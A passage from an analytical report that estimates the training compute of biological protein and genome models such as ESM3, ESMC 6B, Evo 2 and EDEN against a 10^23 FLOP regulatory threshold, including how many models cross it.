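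The number of passes again varied widely between databases. Metagenomic sequences made up 64% of the training text for the first million steps and 37.5% for the last half million. If the rest came from UniRef, the model was trained on UniRef about 50 times over and on the metagenomic databases about ten times. A single pass through all three databases would have taken only 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, so ESMC 6B crossed the line only because its data was repeated. The largest ESM3 would have crossed it in one pass.

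### Why the number of parameters is a poor guide

The formula multiplies parameters by tokens, and developers train protein models of the same size on very different numbers of tokens. In *HyPLM Technical Report*, Lin, Zhou and Zhou (2026) collected figures for several models of around 600 million parameters, including HyPLM-Flash, which they developed at Tencent. The table lists four of these models alongside EvolutionaryScale's two mid-sized models.

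| Model | Parameters | Tokens processed | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-1b | 652 million | 66 billion | 2.6 × 10^20 |
| HyPLM-Flash | 652 million | 726 billion | 2.8 × 10^21 |
| E1-600M | 641 million | 4.0 trillion | 1.5 × 10^22 |
| ESMC 600M | 575 million | 6.2 trillion | 2.2 × 10^22 |
| ESM3 7B | 7.7 billion | 550 billion | 2.5 × 10^22 |
| ESMC 6B | 6.3 billion | 6.2 trillion | 2.4 × 10^23 |

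Among the first four models, the one with the fewest parameters took the most compute to train, about 80 times as much as ESM-1b. ESMC 600M took nearly as much as ESM3 7B, which has 13 times as many parameters. ESM3 7B is larger than ESMC 6B but took about a tenth of the compute, so of the two, only ESMC 6B is above the 10^23 FLOP line.

One reason to train a small model for so long is that it takes less compute to use afterward. Each use requires a forward pass, at 2 × N operations per amino acid. Biohub's ESM Atlas, a map of proteins built from ESMC's output, covers 6.8 billion proteins. If they average 150 amino acids, like the sequences in the three training databases, running a 6.3-billion-parameter model over all of them takes about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Doing the same with a model the size of the largest ESM3 would take 2 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly as much as training ESMC 6B.

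Hayes and colleagues describe this trade-off for ESM3. They first worked out which model size and number of tokens would give the best model for a given amount of training compute, then adjusted the number of tokens for practical matters such as how much people would use the model. That is why the open ESM3 was trained on four times as many tokens as the first model of its size. EvolutionaryScale likewise trained the two smaller ESMC models for longer than was best for training compute alone.

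A developer who wants a popular model that is cheap to run therefore has a reason to train it with more compute, which can push even a fairly small model over a compute threshold. This matters because the executive order's definition set a minimum size of tens of billions of parameters. EvolutionaryScale announced both ESM3 and ESMC while the order was in force. The largest ESM3 model easily met the size requirement. ESMC 6B exceeded the compute threshold but was far too small to meet the size requirement, which shows the order's ambiguity.

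### The release of the ESMC weights

ESMC 6B is also the clearest case of a protein model above the line that anybody can download. Biohub, a research organisation that Priscilla Chan co-founded, released it on 27 May 2026 with ESM Atlas and ESMFold2, a structure predictor built on ESMC 6B. Alexander Rives, the corresponding author of the ESM3 paper, is Biohub's head of science. The ESM Cambrian page, revised since the original announcement, now offers all three sizes under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use.

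Biohub says that before releasing the models, it assessed the risks and tested whether the models made certain tasks relevant to misuse easier. Its website blocks keywords and sequences that correspond to controlled pathogens and toxins. Those blocks cannot apply to downloaded copies of the weights, so the decision to release the weights for download rests on the risk assessment.

### Other protein models of 2025 and 2026

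In December 2026, two searches of the preprint server arXiv and one of the wider web found no other protein model with disclosed training compute above 10^23 FLOP. These searches were too limited to show that none exists.

The most likely omission from this list is Odyssey, a model from the company Anthrogen that reportedly has about 102 billion parameters. A model of that size reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 163 billion training tokens, and all three models described here processed several times that many. Odyssey may well belong on the list, but adding it would require a confirmed token count or compute figure.

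Wider surveys make it less likely that a much larger model is missing. Among the few models with compute estimates in Epoch AI's February 2026 database expansion, the highest training compute was about 10^24 FLOP, which ESM3 had already reached. In its analysis of trends in biology models, Epoch AI also argues that it is unlikely to have missed models far above the trend, because such expensive training runs tend to attract attention. This argument is weaker for models just above 10^23 FLOP.

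Most of the newer protein models with published figures are well below the line. E1-600M, which the company Profluent released in 2025, is below it by a factor of nearly seven, and HyPLM-Flash, from November 2026, by a factor of about 36. Lin, Zhou and Zhou trained HyPLM-Flash with a single pass over 2.6 billion sequences, the opposite of ESMC's approach. They are also training a larger model, HyPLM-Pro, but have not said how large it is or how much compute it will take.

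The table lists the protein models with confirmed figures, in order of announcement. The dates are announcement dates, so each model must have passed 10^23 FLOP some time earlier.

| | xTrimoPGLM-100B | ESM3 98B | ESMC 6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | BioMap and Tsinghua University | EvolutionaryScale | EvolutionaryScale, later Biohub |
| First announced | July 2023 | June 2024 | December 2024 |
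| Parameters | 100 billion | 98.5 billion | 6.3 billion |
| Tokens processed | 1 trillion | 1.8 trillion | 6.2 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 6 × 10^23 | 1.07 × 10^24 | 2.37 × 10^23 |
| Multiple of the line | 6 | 10.7 | 2.4 |
| Source of the figure | Operation count, close to the developers' own 6.2 × 10^23 | Supplement to the *Science* paper | Model card |
| Access | Link to weights in the 2024 paper, sizes not specified | Weights not public | Open weights from Biohub, May 2026 |

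## Genome models above the line

Two genome language models have published training compute figures above 10^23 FLOP. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released Evo 2 40B with NVIDIA and several universities in February 2025. Basecamp Research, a London company, announced the largest EDEN model in January 2026. Each took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly twice as much as the largest ESM3. They used more compute, despite having less than half as many parameters, because each processed more than 9 trillion tokens, against 1.8 trillion for ESM3.

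### Why DNA supplies so many tokens

Evo 2 and EDEN treat every DNA letter as a token. A protein of 300 amino acids gives a protein model 300 tokens, while the DNA that codes for it gives a genome model 900. Most of the DNA in animals and plants doesn't code for protein, so it never appears in a protein database, but a genome model can train on it.

*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, a preprint by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes OpenGenome2, a dataset of 8.84 trillion letters. About 7 trillion come from 15,032 genomes of eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi. Brixi and colleagues started with 10.7 trillion letters of eukaryotic DNA and removed near-duplicate genomes and poor-quality stretches.

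With that much data, a fairly small model can reach 10^23 FLOP without repeating any of it. A model with 1.9 billion parameters reaches that threshold in a single pass through OpenGenome2. The three protein databases used to train ESMC hold roughly 416 billion amino acids, so a model would need 40 billion parameters to reach it in a single pass through them.

Many genome models group several letters into one token. *GENEB* (2026), a comparison of 40 genome models, includes only ten with at least 1 billion parameters, and eight of those group letters. If each token covers six letters, the same DNA yields a sixth as many tokens and takes about a sixth of the compute. However, the model can no longer process letters individually, which is a drawback because a change to one letter can be enough to cause a disease. The largest models in the comparison have 7 billion parameters, and a model of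 that size must train on 2.4 trillion tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP.

### Evo 1

One of those 7-billion-parameter models is Evo 1, the predecessor of Evo 2. Nguyen, Poli and colleagues, in *Sequence modeling and design from molecular to genome scale with Evo*, trained it on 300 billion letters from bacteria, archaea, and the viruses and plasmids found in them. The usual formula gives

6 × 7 billion × 300 billion = 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP

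or about an eighth of the line.

This figure covers only the first of two training stages, in which the model read up to 8,192 letters at once. The second stage extended this limit, called the context, to 131,072 letters. According to *Language Modelling Techniques for Analysing the Impact of Human Genetic Variation*, the first stage took two weeks on 64 chips and the second took two weeks on 128. If each chip did as much work per day in both stages, the second added about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which would bring the total to 3.8 × 10^22, still well below the line.

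A later version, Evo 1.5, extended the first stage of training by half, according to *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model*. This brought that stage to 450 billion tokens and 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP.

### How Evo 2 40B was trained

Evo 2 40B has 40.3 billion parameters and processed 9.3 trillion tokens:

6 × 40.3 billion × 9.3 trillion = 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 22 times the line and 180 times the published figure for Evo 1. (A 7-billion-parameter Evo 2 ended up close to the line.)

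Brixi and colleagues found that training on raw eukaryotic genomes gave poor results because most of that DNA lies outside genes, so they favoured the regions around genes. Although the number of tokens processed is only slightly larger than the dataset, the model must have processed some of those regions several times and may never have processed parts of the rest. They also gave repetitive DNA a tenth of the normal weight when scoring the model's predictions. This doesn't reduce compute, since the model processes repetitive letters like any others.

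Training began with short stretches of DNA and moved on to longer ones. Short stretches take less compute to process and are enough for learning what a gene looks like, while long ones let the model learn how distant parts of a genome relate to each other. The table gives the stages that Brixi and colleagues list, with the compute for each calculated from the usual formula. The last column estimates how much compute attention, the comparison of each letter with the others in the context, adds to that figure.

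| Context (letters) | Tokens | Formula (FLOP) | Added by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 6.6 trillion | 1.6 × 10^24 | 0.3% |
| 8,192 | 1.1 trillion | 2.7 × 10^23 | 3% |
| 131,072 | 200 billion | 4.8 × 10^22 | 43% |
| 262,144 | 200 billion | 4.8 × 10^22 | 85% |
| 1,048,576 | 200 billion | 4.8 × 10^22 | 340% |

The tokens in the table add up to 8.3 trillion, a trillion short of the published total. The gap is in the first two stages, which come to 7.7 trillion tokens in the table but 8.7 trillion elsewhere in the preprint. The larger number is more likely to be right, because it matches the 516,000 training steps of 16.8 million tokens each. If the smaller one were right, the compute would be 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

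### Convolution and attention

A standard transformer uses attention in every layer, and the computation per letter grows in proportion to the context length. At a million letters this takes a great deal of compute, so Evo 2 uses convolution in most of its layers. A convolution slides a filter along the sequence and combines each letter's representation with those of the letters before it.

*Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale* (Ku, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of convolution layer, with filters that span about 7 letters, filters that span about 128, and filters that can span the whole context. The short filters pick up local patterns, and a few attention layers let the model retrieve a specific piece of sequence from far away. To test this retrieval, Brixi and colleagues hid a 100-letter sequence in a million random letters,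 and the model could still use it.

The convolutions add very little to the operation count. Convolutions with a 128-letter filter take about 2 million operations per letter in the forward pass, compared with 1.6 billion for an average layer's parameters. At 40 billion parameters, Ku and colleagues measured training speeds 1.2 to 2.9 times those of a well-optimised transformer.

### What the published figure leaves out

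Brixi and colleagues note that their estimate ignores number precision and context length. Accounting for context length would raise it. The 7-billion-parameter models that Ku and colleagues tested have 5 attention layers out of 32. If Evo 2 40B has the same proportion, about 8 of its 50 layers use attention, as the last column of the table assumes. On that assumption, attention adds 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP over the whole run, or half as much if the software skips comparisons with later letters, which are hidden from the model. The total rises to between 2.4 and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The increase is only 5 to 11%, but that is more than 10^23 FLOP, and most of it comes from the last 2% of the tokens.

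Speed measurements support this estimate. In NVIDIA's *Evo2 Recipe*, a guide to training these models, 512 H100 chips took 48 seconds to process two sequences of 2 million letters each with the 40-billion-parameter model. The usual formula, which omits attention, implies that the chips ran at only 4% of their peak 16-bit speed. Including attention raises that to 18–32%, which is much more believable. Ku and colleagues counted operations exactly when they measured speed, because the usual approximations fail at very long contexts.

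Evo 2's training used 8-bit numbers for much of its arithmetic. An H100 processes these about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, but the number of operations is the same. If each 8-bit operation counted as half, the total could fall to about 1.1 × 10^24, still 11 times the 10^23 line. Neither the executive order nor Epoch AI discounts 8-bit operations this way, so the published figure is, if anything, slightly too low.

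NVIDIA's *Understanding the Language of Life's Biomolecules Across Evolution at a New Scale* reports that the model trained on 2,048 H100 chips, but not for how long. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers. At the usual 30 to 50% utilisation, the run would have taken 25 to 42 days. That is plausible, but a published running time would be needed to check the compute estimate properly.

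At that pace, the model passed 10^23 FLOP within the first two days of training. The preprint came out about a month after President Trump revoked the executive order, so Evo 2 very probably passed the threshold while the order was in force. It also had the "tens of billions" of parameters specified in the order's definition, and nearly all its training data was DNA or RNA sequence.

The journal version, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, appeared in *Nature* in March 2026. Its abstract gives 9 trillion base pairs, while the preprint gives 9.3 trillion. The difference is probably rounding, and using the lower figure would reduce the compute estimate by only 3%.

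### Evo 2 beside other models

Brixi and colleagues compare Evo 2 with other biological models and with models trained on text or program code. Their figures, from largest to smallest, are:

| Model | Training data | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Text | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.64 × 10^25 |
| Falcon 180B | Text | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.78 × 10^24 |
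| DeepSeek V3 | Text | 37 billion active | 14.8 trillion | 3.28 × 10^24 |
| Evo 2 40B | DNA | 40.3 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.25 × 10^24 |
| ESM3 98B | Protein | 98 billion | 771 billion | 1.07 × 10^24 |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Protein | 100 billion | 1 trillion | 6.00 × 10^23 |
| OLMo 2 13B | Text | 13 billion | 5.6 trillion | 4.37 × 10^23 |
| StarCoder 2 15B | Code | 15 billion | 4.3 trillion | 3.87 × 10^23 |
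| Pythia 12B | Text | 12 billion | 300 billion | 2.16 × 10^22 |
| Evo 1 | DNA | 7 billion | 300 billion | 1.26 × 10^22 |

Every row follows the formula except ESM3's, which lists unique tokens instead of tokens processed.

Evo 2 used about two thirds as much compute as DeepSeek V3, a leading Chinese chatbot model released two months earlier. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in the table, used 16 times as much as Evo 2. Even OLMo 2 and StarCoder 2, which are modest for text and code models, used about four times the 10^23 FLOP threshold for biological models.

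### EDEN

The largest EDEN model has 28 billion parameters. *Designing AI-programmable therapeutics with the EDEN family of foundation models* (Munsamy, Ayres and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model was trained on 9.7 trillion letters of DNA with up to 1.95 × 10^24 FLOP. The data comes from BaseData, Basecamp Research's private collection of DNA from soil, water, animal guts and other environments.

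The published parameter and token counts don't quite reproduce the compute figure:

6 × 28 billion × 9.7 trillion ≈ 1.63 × 10^24 FLOP

The reported figure is a fifth higher, which the number of tokens processed in training may explain. Munsamy and colleagues trained the model for 640,920 steps, each with 2,016 windows of 8,192 tokens, for a total of 10.6 trillion tokens. Basecamp Research (2026) also gave the number as "over 10 trillion" in its announcement. Neighbouring windows overlap by 200 letters, so the model processed some letters twice, and blank padding in windows that the DNA didn't fill probably accounts for the rest of the extra tokens. With 10.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.78 × 10^24 FLOP.

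The simple formula also leaves out attention. EDEN is an ordinary transformer, modelled on Llama 3.1, and uses attention in all 48 layers. Even with a context of only 8,192 letters, attention adds 9 to 17%, for a total of 1.9 to 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The reported 1.95 × 10^24 is within that range, so it probably includes attention, while Evo 2's figure does not. Evo 2 took about a quarter more compute than EDEN when both are counted by the simple formula.

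For the smaller EDEN models, Munsamy and colleagues calculated training compute by multiplying the chips' measured speed by the running time. Training software usually gets that speed by dividing an operation count by the time taken, so this method normally recovers the same count and doesn't independently check it.

EDEN was trained on 1,008 H200 chips, which have the same peak speed as H100s but more memory. At 30 to 50% utilisation, the run would have taken 45 to 75 days. In its announcement, Basecamp Research calls the model comparable in scale to "GPT-4 class models". That is generous, since Llama 3.1 405B, a model in that class, took nearly 19 times as much compute.

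Before training the 28-billion-parameter EDEN, Munsamy and colleagues trained models with 100 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on 350 billion letters each. The largest of these took about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, so only the 28-billion-parameter model exceeds 10^23 FLOP. The team measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely letters that would be as hard to predict. Random guessing among four letters gives a perplexity of 4, and these models scored about 2.75 to 3.5. Each tenfold increase in compute lowered perplexity by about 12% on BaseData and about 10% on the environmental part of OpenGenome2. The 28-billion-parameter model's perplexity was close to the trend from the smaller models.

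The choice of a transformer is surprising because, in the Evo 1 work, Nguyen and colleagues had trained more than 300 small models on DNA and found transformers worse than the alternatives at every compute budget. *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models*, a 2026 conference poster from Basecamp Research, reports that the transformer did best at 7 billion parameters, ahead of designs like Evo 2's. The two comparisons used different data, model sizes and measures, so they don't show which design uses compute more efficiently.

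Munsamy and colleagues also tested EDEN's designs in the laboratory. Of 33 short proteins designed to kill bacteria, 32 worked. Other designs were enzymes that insert long pieces of DNA at chosen places in the human genome.

Both teams removed viruses that infect eukaryotes, including humans, from their training data. Brixi and colleagues found that, as intended, Evo 2's scores for mutations in human virus proteins did not correlate with laboratory measurements. They warn that further training could undo this protection. This matters more for Evo 2 than for EDEN because anyone can download Evo 2's weights, code and data. Basecamp Research offers a connector that lets the chatbot Claude use EDEN to design antibiotics and rank vaccine targets.

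### Other candidates

The strongest candidate for a third entry is Evo 2 20B, a later model in the same family. According to the *Evo 2* code repository, it matches the 40-billion-parameter model at double the speed. A model with 20 billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after 833 billion tokens, less than a tenth of what the 40-billion-parameter model processed. Evo 2 20B probably belongs on the list, but adding it would require a confirmed token count. Its total compute also depends on whether the developers trained it from scratch or derived it from the larger model.

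Zhejiang Lab in China develops the Genos family of genome models. Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conditional Computation*, gave such models a table of common DNA patterns to look up, so that they don't have to work the patterns out from single letters. This improved results on some tasks by up to 14%. The technique makes better use of a given amount of compute, so it is little evidence of how much compute Genos took. Placing Genos above 10^23 FLOP would again require confirmed parameter and token counts.

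The table lists the two genome models with confirmed figures above the line, with Evo 1 for comparison.

| | Evo 1 | Evo 2 40B | EDEN 28B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Arc Institute, Stanford and Together AI | Arc Institute, NVIDIA and universities | Basecamp Research and NVIDIA |
| Date | Journal publication November 2024 | Preprint February 2025, journal version March 2026 | Announced January 2026 |
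| Parameters | 7 billion | 40.3 billion | 28 billion |
| Tokens processed | 300 billion in the first stage | 9.3 trillion | 10.6 trillion, from 9.7 trillion letters |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.26 × 10^22 | 2.25 × 10^24 | 1.95 × 10^24 |
| Multiple of the line | 0.13 | 22 | 20 |
| Source of the figure | Operation count in the Evo 2 preprint, first stage only | Operation count in the preprint, without attention | Developers' preprint, probably with attention |

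## Models close to the line

Compute estimates for three well-known models (Meta's ESM2-15B, the Arc Institute's Evo 2 7B and Profluent's ProGen3-46B) are so close to 10^23 FLOP that whether each model exceeds it depends on the inputs used in the calculation. Epoch AI's confidence grades are little help in deciding, because even the best grade allows an error of a factor of three, while ESM2-15B and Evo 2 7B are within about 30% of the threshold.

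### ESM2-15B

ESM2 is a family of protein language models that Meta released in 2022, with between 8 million and 15 billion parameters. The largest model would reach 10^23 FLOP if trained on 1.11 trillion tokens. The usual figure for its training is 1 trillion tokens, which gives 9 × 10^22 FLOP, but there are at least four different token counts.

| Where the count comes from | Tokens processed | Training compute (FLOP) |
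|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' comparison table | 864 billion | 7.8 × 10^22 |
| 45 passes over about 20 billion amino acids | 900 billion | 8.1 × 10^22 |
| The usual round figure | 1 trillion | 9.0 × 10^22 |
| Steps and batch size given for ESM2-150M | 1.024 trillion | 9.2 × 10^22 |

Chen and colleagues use two of these counts, 864 billion in their table and 1 trillion in their text. The 900 billion comes from another paper by BioMap and Tsinghua University, *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The paper reports that the ESM2 models with at least 150 million parameters processed "nearly 1 trillion tokens" in 45 passes over a dataset of about 20 billion unique amino acids, or about 900 billion in total.

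The original ESM2 papers don't report training FLOP for ESM2-150M, so Martínez and colleagues estimated it from 500,000 training steps of 2,048,000 tokens each. Their lower and upper bounds are about 9% apart. That gap hardly matters for ESM2-150M, which is far below 10^23 FLOP, but adding 9% to ESM2-15B's 9.2 × 10^22 FLOP would bring it to 1.0 × 10^23.

The count of 864 billion is probably the best of the four, because Chen and colleagues list it for the 15-billion-parameter model itself. The others describe the whole family or a model a hundredth of the size, and the largest model's training run is the most expensive, so a developer has the most reason to cut it short. That makes 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP the best estimate. Even if the model processed 2,048 amino acids at a time, attention would add less than 7%, raising the highest of the four estimates to 9.8 × 10^22 FLOP, still below 10^23.

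A literal reading of the executive order might put Meta's model over 10^23 FLOP, because the order referred to the computing power used in training and made no exception for repeated work. If Meta saved memory as BioMap did, by recalculating intermediate results, its chips performed about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. The total would then be 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP with 864 billion tokens and 1.2 × 10^23 with 1.024 trillion.

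A hardware estimate could not settle the matter either, because the uncertainty about utilisation is larger than the distance to the 10^23 FLOP line. Epoch AI uses a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 operations per second for a V100 chip. Utilisation rates of 30% and 50% are both normal, and at that peak speed a run of 25,000 chip-days would use 8.1 × 10^22 FLOP at 30% and 1.35 × 10^23 FLOP at 50%.

Model cards can be even vaguer. The Hugging Face card for *esm2 t48 15B UR50D* gives the size of the training data as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. With 15 billion parameters, the model would have taken between 9 × 10^19 and 9 × 10^23 FLOP to train.

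Whether ESM2-15B falls above or below 10^23 FLOP is a poor guide to what it can do. Cheng and colleagues describe it as marginally better than the 3-billion-parameter ESM2, though it took roughly five times as much compute to train. According to EvolutionaryScale, ESMC 600M approaches the performance of ESM2-15B, and it took about a quarter as much compute to train.

### Evo 2 7B

Brixi and colleagues trained the smaller Evo 2 on 2.4 trillion tokens. At that token count, a model exceeds 10^23 FLOP if it has more than 6.94 billion parameters, so the result depends on how the parameter count is rounded. Using the "7B" in the model's name gives 1.01 × 10^23 FLOP, just above the threshold. The model card, NVIDIA's *arc / evo2-7b-forward* (2025), also lists the size as 7 billion.

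The exact number is lower. Two pages for converted copies of the model list its dimensions. Hugging Face's *Evo2 7B 8K* gives about 6.5 billion parameters for the base version, which reads up to 8,192 letters at once, and Hugging Face's *Evo2 7B 1M* gives about 6.6 billion for the final version, which reads up to a million. The final version has 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and an inner width of 11,264. In the usual arrangement, each layer has four square matrices for combining information from different letters and three larger ones for processing each letter separately. This gives

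32 × (4 × 4,096² + 3 × 4,096 × 11,264) ≈ 6.58 billion parameters

6 × 6.58 billion × 2.4 trillion ≈ 9.5 × 10^22 FLOP

The size of the downloadable file gives a rough check on Evo 2 7B's training compute. The Arc Institute's file for the final version, on its *evo2_7b* page, is 13.8 gigabytes. The file stores numbers in two-byte and four-byte formats, so it can hold at most 6.9 billion parameters. Even with that many parameters, the usual formula gives 9.9 × 10^22 FLOP, which puts Evo 2 7B just below the line.

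The formula omits attention, but this model uses attention in 5 of its 32 layers. With a context of 8,192 letters, attention adds about 5%, which brings the total to just under 10^23. With a million letters, attention alone takes about 6.5 times as many operations as the formula counts. Training on about 20 billion tokens at that length would push the total over 10^23, or about 40 billion if the software skips comparisons with later letters. Either amount is less than 2% of the model's training tokens. Evo 2 40B processed 200 billion tokens at a million letters, and Brixi and colleagues extended this model to the same length.

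Evo 2 7B is therefore below 10^23 FLOP by the standard formula, but very probably above it when attention is included. Including attention fits the executive order better, because attention is part of the computing power used to train the model and, unlike repeated computation, doesn't result from how the engineers set up the run.

The Evo 2 preprint's abstract mentions 9.3 trillion base pairs and then both model sizes, but only the 40-billion-parameter model was trained on that many. Using that figure for Evo 2 7B would overestimate its training compute at 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP and make a borderline model look clearly above the 10^23 threshold.

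### ProGen3-46B

Profluent's ProGen3-46B, released in 2025, generates proteins one amino acid at a time. *From Words to Amino Acids* describes the ProGen3 family as sparse mixture-of-experts models, so the compute formula uses only the active parameters, not all 46 billion.

The share of active parameters makes a big difference to where the line falls.

| Share of parameters active | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10^23 FLOP |
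|---|---|---|
| 100% | 46 billion | 362 billion |
| 50% | 23 billion | 725 billion |
| 25% | 11.5 billion | 1.45 trillion |
| 12.5% | 5.8 billion | 2.9 trillion |

If all its parameters are counted, ProGen3-46B would pass 10^23 FLOP after fewer tokens than were used for any of the three protein models clearly above the line. It is more realistic to assume that each token uses about a quarter of the parameters, which is roughly the share in a design with eight experts that uses two per token. Training would then have taken 6.9 × 10^22 FLOP if Profluent used as many tokens as xTrimoPGLM-100B was trained on, and 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP if it used as many as the largest ESM3.

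Large protein models of this period mostly processed more than 1.45 trillion tokens. The largest ESM3 processed 1.8 trillion, ESMC 6B 6.2 trillion, and Profluent's own E1-600M 4.0 trillion. Judging from these similar models, ProGen3-46B is more likely above the line than below it, but if only an eighth of its parameters are active, it is probably below. Settling the question would require both the active parameter count and the number of tokens processed.

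### The next tier

In early 2024, Epoch AI counted more than a dozen biological models within a factor of ten of 10^23 FLOP. The group has grown since then, partly because developers now train small models for much longer. The table gives current estimates of training compute for some models in this group, from largest to smallest.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 7B | 9.5 × 10^22 | Formula, without attention |
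| ESM2-15B | 7.8 to 9.2 × 10^22 | Formula, with different token counts |
| Evo 1 | About 3.8 × 10^22 | Formula for the first stage, chip time for the second |
| ESM3 7B | 2.5 × 10^22 | Formula |
| ESMC 600M | 2.2 × 10^22 | Developers' figure |
| ESM2-3B | About 1.8 × 10^22 | 3 billion parameters, about 1 trillion tokens |
| BioMap's 10.7-billion-parameter model | Up to 1.8 × 10^22 | Same budget as ESM2-3B |
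| E1-600M | 1.5 × 10^22 | Formula |
| ProGen2-xlarge | 1.3 × 10^22 | 6.4 billion parameters, 350 billion tokens |
| BioMap's 7.2-billion-parameter model | Up to 1.3 × 10^22 | Same budget as ProGen2-xlarge |
| ProtT5-XXL and Nucleotide Transformer | 10^22 or more | Epoch AI's 2024 estimates |

Epoch AI's 2024 list of models trained with 10^22 FLOP or more also included ProtBERT, an early protein model with 420 million parameters. Martínez and colleagues give ProtBERT 6.0 × 10^21 FLOP, which would put it below this tier. Placing models near the tier's lower edge is as uncertain as placing them near the 10^23 line, but it matters to fewer people.

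The two BioMap models come from Cheng and colleagues' study of how best to divide a given amount of compute between model size and training data. They trained more than 300 models with up to 10.7 billion parameters. For models that predict hidden amino acids, as ESM2 does, they found that with ten times as much compute, the model should be about six times as large and the data only 1.7 times. For models that generate sequences from left to right, as ProGen2 does, the model should be four times as large and the data three times. They then used these rules to design one model with the same training compute as ESM2-3B and another with the same as ProGen2-xlarge, and report that both did better than the originals on a range of tasks.

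Extended to 10^23 FLOP, their formulas give an optimum of about 44 billion parameters and 390 billion tokens for a model that predicts hidden amino acids, and about 25 billion parameters and 600 to 700 billion tokens for one that generates sequences from left to right. This is a long extrapolation, because the formulas are based on training runs of up to 10^21 FLOP. ESM2-15B, a model of the first kind, has about a third as many parameters as the formulas give and was trained on more than twice as many tokens.

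A protein model that followed these rules would meet the executive order's two conditions, 10^23 FLOP and "tens of billions of parameters", at about the same point. But developers prefer to train smaller models for longer, so a model can meet the compute condition without meeting the size condition. Of the models nearest the line, Evo 2 7B clearly misses the size condition, and it is unclear whether ESM2-15B's 15 billion parameters count as "tens of billions".

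### Specialised models

The largest specialised models, such as Google DeepMind's structure predictor AlphaFold 3, are harder to place above or below 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI notes that biological models vary so much in design that their compute is much harder to estimate than that of language models, most of which use one of a few well-understood designs. The 6 × N × D formula greatly underestimates compute for structure predictors, so it has to be estimated from the chips used and how long they ran.

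Epoch AI had compute estimates for 97 specialised models and 66 language models. Among those that were one of the four largest of their kind at release, the language models used about ten times as much compute. A tenth of ESMC 6B's compute is 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, and a tenth of Evo 2 40B's is 2.3 × 10^23. This suggests that most of the top specialised models are below 10^23 FLOP, though one could have crossed it. AlphaFold 3 most likely belongs in the tier between 10^22 and 10^23, but this is a guess based on the group, not an estimate for the model.

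Training a model with 10^23 FLOP on A100 chips at 30 to 50% utilisation would take between 7,400 and 12,400 chip-days, or 29 to 48 days on a cluster of 256 chips. A large company could afford this, so the absence of specialised models above the line is probably because their developers haven't needed that much compute. The experimental data these models learn from is also scarce. Epoch AI's 2024 report counted 213,000 entries in the Protein Data Bank, the main collection of measured protein structures, compared with billions of known protein sequences.

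The training compute of a structure predictor built on a language model includes the compute used to train the base model. ESMFold uses ESM2-3B, so its total includes that model's 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, approximately. The folding part of BioMap's xT-Fold has only about 90 million parameters, but the predictor also contains all of xTrimoPGLM-100B, whose training compute alone puts it above 10^23 FLOP.

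### How many models are above the line

The number of models above 10^23 FLOP depends on how the doubtful cases are classified. The three counts below treat each separately published model size as one model. They exclude fine-tuned versions, structure predictors built on a model already counted, and models that developers have not publicly described.

| Count | Models above 10^23 FLOP | Which models |
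|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | xTrimoPGLM-100B, ESM3 98B, ESMC 6B, Evo 2 40B, EDEN 28B |
| Central | 9 | The low count plus Evo 2 20B, Odyssey, Evo 2 7B and ProGen3-46B |
| High | 11 | The central count plus ESM2-15B and the largest Genos model |

The low count includes only models whose training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP when calculated with the standard formula from published parameter and token counts. All five exceed that threshold by more than a factor of two, so ordinary errors in the inputs would not remove any of them from the count.

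The central count adds every model that is more likely above 10^23 FLOP than below it, counting attention but not repeated work. Evo 2 20B and Odyssey are included because each would cross the line after far fewer tokens than similar models processed. Evo 2 7B is included because attention is counted. ProGen3-46B, the least certain of the four, is included based on a guess about its active parameters. Each of the four could be below the line, so a true count of eight would not be surprising.

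The high count includes every model still in doubt. It is correct only if Meta's chips repeated work and that work counts towards the threshold, and if Zhejiang Lab trained its largest Genos model on a scale comparable to the Evo 2 models. Both assumptions are possible, but there is little direct evidence for either.

Classifying models only as above or below the line hides these differences. A copy of Epoch AI's database on DataHub allows for uncertainty, with separate fields for the lower and upper bounds of a model's training compute and a field labelled "Possibly over 1e23 FLOP". ESM2-15B, Evo 2 7B and ProGen3-46B all fit that label.

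The count would stay low if the threshold were doubled or halved. At 2 × 10^23 FLOP, the same five models would qualify, since the smallest of them, ESMC 6B, is at 2.4 × 10^23. Lowering the threshold to 5 × 10^22 would add only ESM2-15B and Evo 2 7B, for a total of seven. The next largest model with a compute estimate, Evo 1, is at about 3.8 × 10^22.

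## What is counted as one model, and what cannot be seen

About 97% of the parameters in ESMFold2, Biohub's structure predictor, belong to ESMC 6B, which took 2.37 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The counts of 5, 9 and 11 models above 10^23 FLOP exclude ESMFold2, but Epoch AI's method of calculating training compute would put it above that threshold. The total also depends on how to count text models trained partly on biology, and on how many large training runs companies have not disclosed.

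### Models built on other models

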